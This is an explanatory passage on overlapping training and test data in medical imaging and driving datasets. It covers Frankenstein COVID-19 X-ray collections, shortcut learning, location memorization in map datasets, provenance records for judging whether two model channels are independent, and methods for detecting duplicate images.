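Thirty-two of the 61 papers used public images. Some of these images came from what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and redistribute under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realizing that one collection already contained another. Thirteen papers reported testing on outside data, but in one case the outside dataset included both collections used to train the model.

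Two later reviews traced which collections contain which others: *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* by Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) and *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* by Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023). The Cohen collection in the table consists of images from publications and medical websites.

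| Two collections | What they share |
| --- | --- |
| Cohen and ML Hannover | All of ML Hannover |
| Cohen and a Kaggle upload called "bachrr" | The same cases |
| ChestX-ray14 and RSNA Pneumonia | All of RSNA Pneumonia |
| COVIDx and COVID-QU | Images from Cohen, RSNA Pneumonia and a Qatar University collection |

One team trained its model on the Cohen collection and validated it on ML Hannover. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues examined 201 peer-reviewed papers and found that 68% used the Cohen collection. If a hospital had picked two of these papers at random and used one paper's model to check the other's, both models would have depended on that collection about 46% of the time.

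Researchers were still pooling overlapping collections in 2026, when *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* combined ChestX-ray14 and RSNA Pneumonia with two COVID-19 collections. Its team removed duplicate images but acknowledged that it could not guarantee that the training and validation sets contained different patients.

Overlap between training and test data can hide joint failures. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 10% of new patients' images but never on images they trained on. If 80% of the test images are copies from both models' training data, the test will show a joint failure rate of 2%.

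But copies don't always raise scores. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 82.9% of one public collection of brain scans was also in another. Within the larger collection, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy in the training data. When Vangala and colleagues removed these images from the test, the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of nine networks rose slightly, by 0.009 on average. The networks had apparently not memorized individual scans. A score that stays the same after copies are removed therefore doesn't show that the test is sound.

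### Models that recognized the source

In 16 of the 61 COVID-19 papers, the comparison group included X-rays of children aged one to five from a dataset collected in Guangzhou, China. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults rather than detecting the disease. Two models trained this way would both be likely to miss COVID-19 in a child, even if their COVID-19 images came from different hospitals.

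In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the center of each image with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The network's AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. (AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) In many papers, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from elsewhere, so a network could give the right diagnosis just by recognizing the collection.

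In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models on a typical mixture of this kind. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on the markers that radiographers place in the picture to show left and right, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of disease.

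A developer can check for this problem before training a network. Vangala and colleagues gave a simple model only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, and it separated brain scans with and without tumors with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. A ResNet-50 given the images reached 0.967. The ResNet-50 was not given the file properties, but the way a source scans and processes its images also leaves traces in the pixels. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) found that three of six public mammography datasets failed at least one similar check. In one of them, no positive image had the same dimensions as any negative image.

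### The same streets in training and testing

Driving datasets can have a similar problem with places, as with the nuScenes streets that mapping systems could memorize. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found a milder version of the problem in Argoverse 2. In the table, "near" means within five meters, and the scores are for one mapping system, MapTRv2, using cameras only and retrained for each split:

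| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation samples near a training sample | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test samples near a training sample | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Score with the original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score with separate areas | 26.2 | 55.2 |

MapTRv2 scored only 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2 when the training and validation data came from different cities or districts. Another system, trained on the original nuScenes split, drew a side road that none of the car's cameras could see, apparently because it had memorized the map of that location.

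Training MapTRv2 on about four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 points when training and test areas were separate. The extra frames therefore made the original test even more misleading.

Two mapping channels that have memorized the same streets could fail together after roadworks by both drawing the old layout. This is an inference, since the paper tested each system alone. The results apply to mapping, not to detecting cars or pedestrians, which don't stay in one place.

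In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker about overlap between training and test data. The engineers tended to discover it through odd results rather than with dedicated tools, and relied mostly on experience and shared knowledge to prevent it. A record of each frame's position would let a developer calculate the overlap before training.

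### Comparing two channel records

To support an independence claim, a provenance record has to trace each channel's dataset back to the original recordings. The dataset's name is not enough, as COVIDx and COVID-QU show. The developer lists the dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources, and so on down to the original recordings. Any recording on both channels' lists is shared.

If two vendors each invent their own pseudonyms for annotators, a freelancer who works for both will look like two people. An outside auditor could generate the pseudonyms from identity documents with a secret key, so that each person has the same pseudonym at both vendors without either vendor learning who else employs them.

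Here are two invented records for a pair of pedestrian detectors:

| Field | Channel A | Channel B | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 4,000 listed drives | 3,500 listed drives | Excluded: no drive is in both lists |
| Places | Munich, Hamburg | Munich, Lyon | Present: 9% of B's frames are within five meters of one of A's |
| Dates | March to September 2025 | April to October 2025 | Present: neither has winter |
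| Sensors | Lidar L1 | Camera C4, with boxes drawn using lidar L1 | Present: both sets of labels depend on L1 |
| Guideline | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0, adapted from 3.2 | Present: 41 of 46 rules are the same |
| Vendor and subcontractors | P, no subcontractors | Q, subcontractor not named | Unknown |
| Annotators | 60 pseudonyms from P | 45 pseudonyms from Q | Unknown: the vendors used different keys |
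| Labeling model | None | Detector D, version 2.1 | Excluded |
| Starting network | None | Public network N | Excluded |
| Reviewers | R1 to R6 | R5 to R9 | Present: R5 and R6 reviewed both |
| Reference set | T, labeled under version 3.2 | T | Present: T may repeat mistakes in the training labels |

The developer can claim that the channels share no drives, labeling model or starting network, but not that they are independent, because each unknown entry has to count as a possible common cause until someone resolves it. The developer could ask Q to name its subcontractor, and could have an auditor issue new pseudonyms.

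The entries marked "present" need different responses. Winter drives would fill the gap in dates, and new reviewers could check a sample of the labels that R5 and R6 approved. The 41 shared rules matter more, because a mistake in any of them affects every label made under it. The developer needs a shared reference set to count joint failures, but the set's labels could follow a separate guideline.

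An "excluded" entry is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If P's annotators consulted a model without telling anyone, the record would still show "none". Suppliers may also have no reason to keep such details unless their contracts require it.

### Datasheets, Croissant and provenance audits

Several existing tools can fill parts of such a record:

| Tool | What it can hold or find | What it leaves open |
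| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasheet | A description of how people collected the data, its intended uses and its known limits | Whether the text is complete |
| Croissant file | The dataset's files, structure and documentation, in a form that software can read | Whether the entries are true |
| Data Provenance Card | The sources, lineage and license of a text dataset | Overlap that nobody documented |
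| Duplicate detection | Copies of the same image | Different images of the same patient or street |

A datasheet could cover most of the fields in the invented records, but it is written for people to read, so somebody would have to compare two datasheets by hand. Good documentation was rare among the COVID-19 collections. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues identified more than 100, but only nine met their criteria for a detailed assessment of bias, and most of the 201 papers relied on collections other than those nine.

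Croissant is a metadata format based on JSON-LD, a standard for linked data, so a program could compare two records field by field. According to *CroissantMiner* (2026), the dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires all dataset submissions in 2026 to include Croissant files with the format's "Responsible AI" metadata. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors reported difficulties with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data and generating the metadata.

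Public platforms usually generate Croissant files, which doesn't help a carmaker that can't upload its recordings. *Croissant Baker* (2026) introduced a tool that generates the file on the owner's own computers. The tool's output matched existing reference metadata in 97% to 100% of cases across several fields. But such a tool can only describe what is in the folder, so if nobody wrote down the subcontractor's name, the developer still has to ask for it.

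*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), whose team included legal experts, traced the sources, licenses and lineage of 1,858 text datasets that others had compiled and that are used to fine-tune language models. Its provenance cards could show that two models' datasets derive from a common source. A developer of driving systems would need a similar audit of recordings and labels.

### Finding copies without a record

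When records are missing, developers can compare the images themselves. The simplest method is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. This finds only exact copies. In the larger of Vangala and colleagues' two brain-scan collections, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-identical image in the training data, but none had an exact copy there.

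Perceptual hashes encode the rough pattern of an image, so they tolerate small changes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe their use in finding overlap between training and test images in driving data. But different images of similar scenes can also get similar hashes. Vangala and colleagues found that a perceptual hash with a common setting flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where their other checks found no copies. They got better results by shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels and requiring a correlation of at least 0.98 for a match.

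*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared images using the output of a neural network and found overlap in all seven photo collections it examined. The overlap affected up to 10% of images and usually inflated test scores. The study used a strict threshold to avoid false matches. In a trial, this threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of copies that had been rotated, cropped, recolored or otherwise changed. A search like this can prove that two channels share images, but they may still share some if it finds none.

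Even a perfect search for copies would miss different images of the same subject, such as two slices through one tumor or two photographs of one intersection taken on different days. Vangala and colleagues recovered patient identifiers for 201 of the 1,600 test images and found that 95.5% of these had another image of the same patient in the training data. Finding such links requires patient identifiers or map positions, so the record needs to include them.

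### Shared difficulties that leave no record

Even if the developer fixes every "present" entry and resolves every "unknown" one, both channels could still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes just beyond the headlights. That person is hard to see in anyone's recordings, so the difficulty function is high for both channels. No field in the record would show this, because the two teams' work had nothing in common.

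Medical practice can have the same effect. Staff normally X-ray a patient's chest while the patient stands, with the rays passing through the body from back to front. For patients too ill to get up, they use a portable scanner, and the rays pass from front to back. Two models from hospitals with no patients, staff or equipment in common could both learn to treat the portable view as a sign of severe disease, and both might then underestimate a severe case in someone who can still stand. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognize the view at new hospitals too, so a test on outside data may not expose the shortcut.

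The developer therefore still has to run both channels on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. The records help the developer choose those inputs. For the two pedestrian detectors, the test should include winter drives, people to whom the 41 shared rules apply, and streets new to both channels. It should also include a random sample from the whole operational design domain, because the records don't indicate where the remaining joint failures will be.
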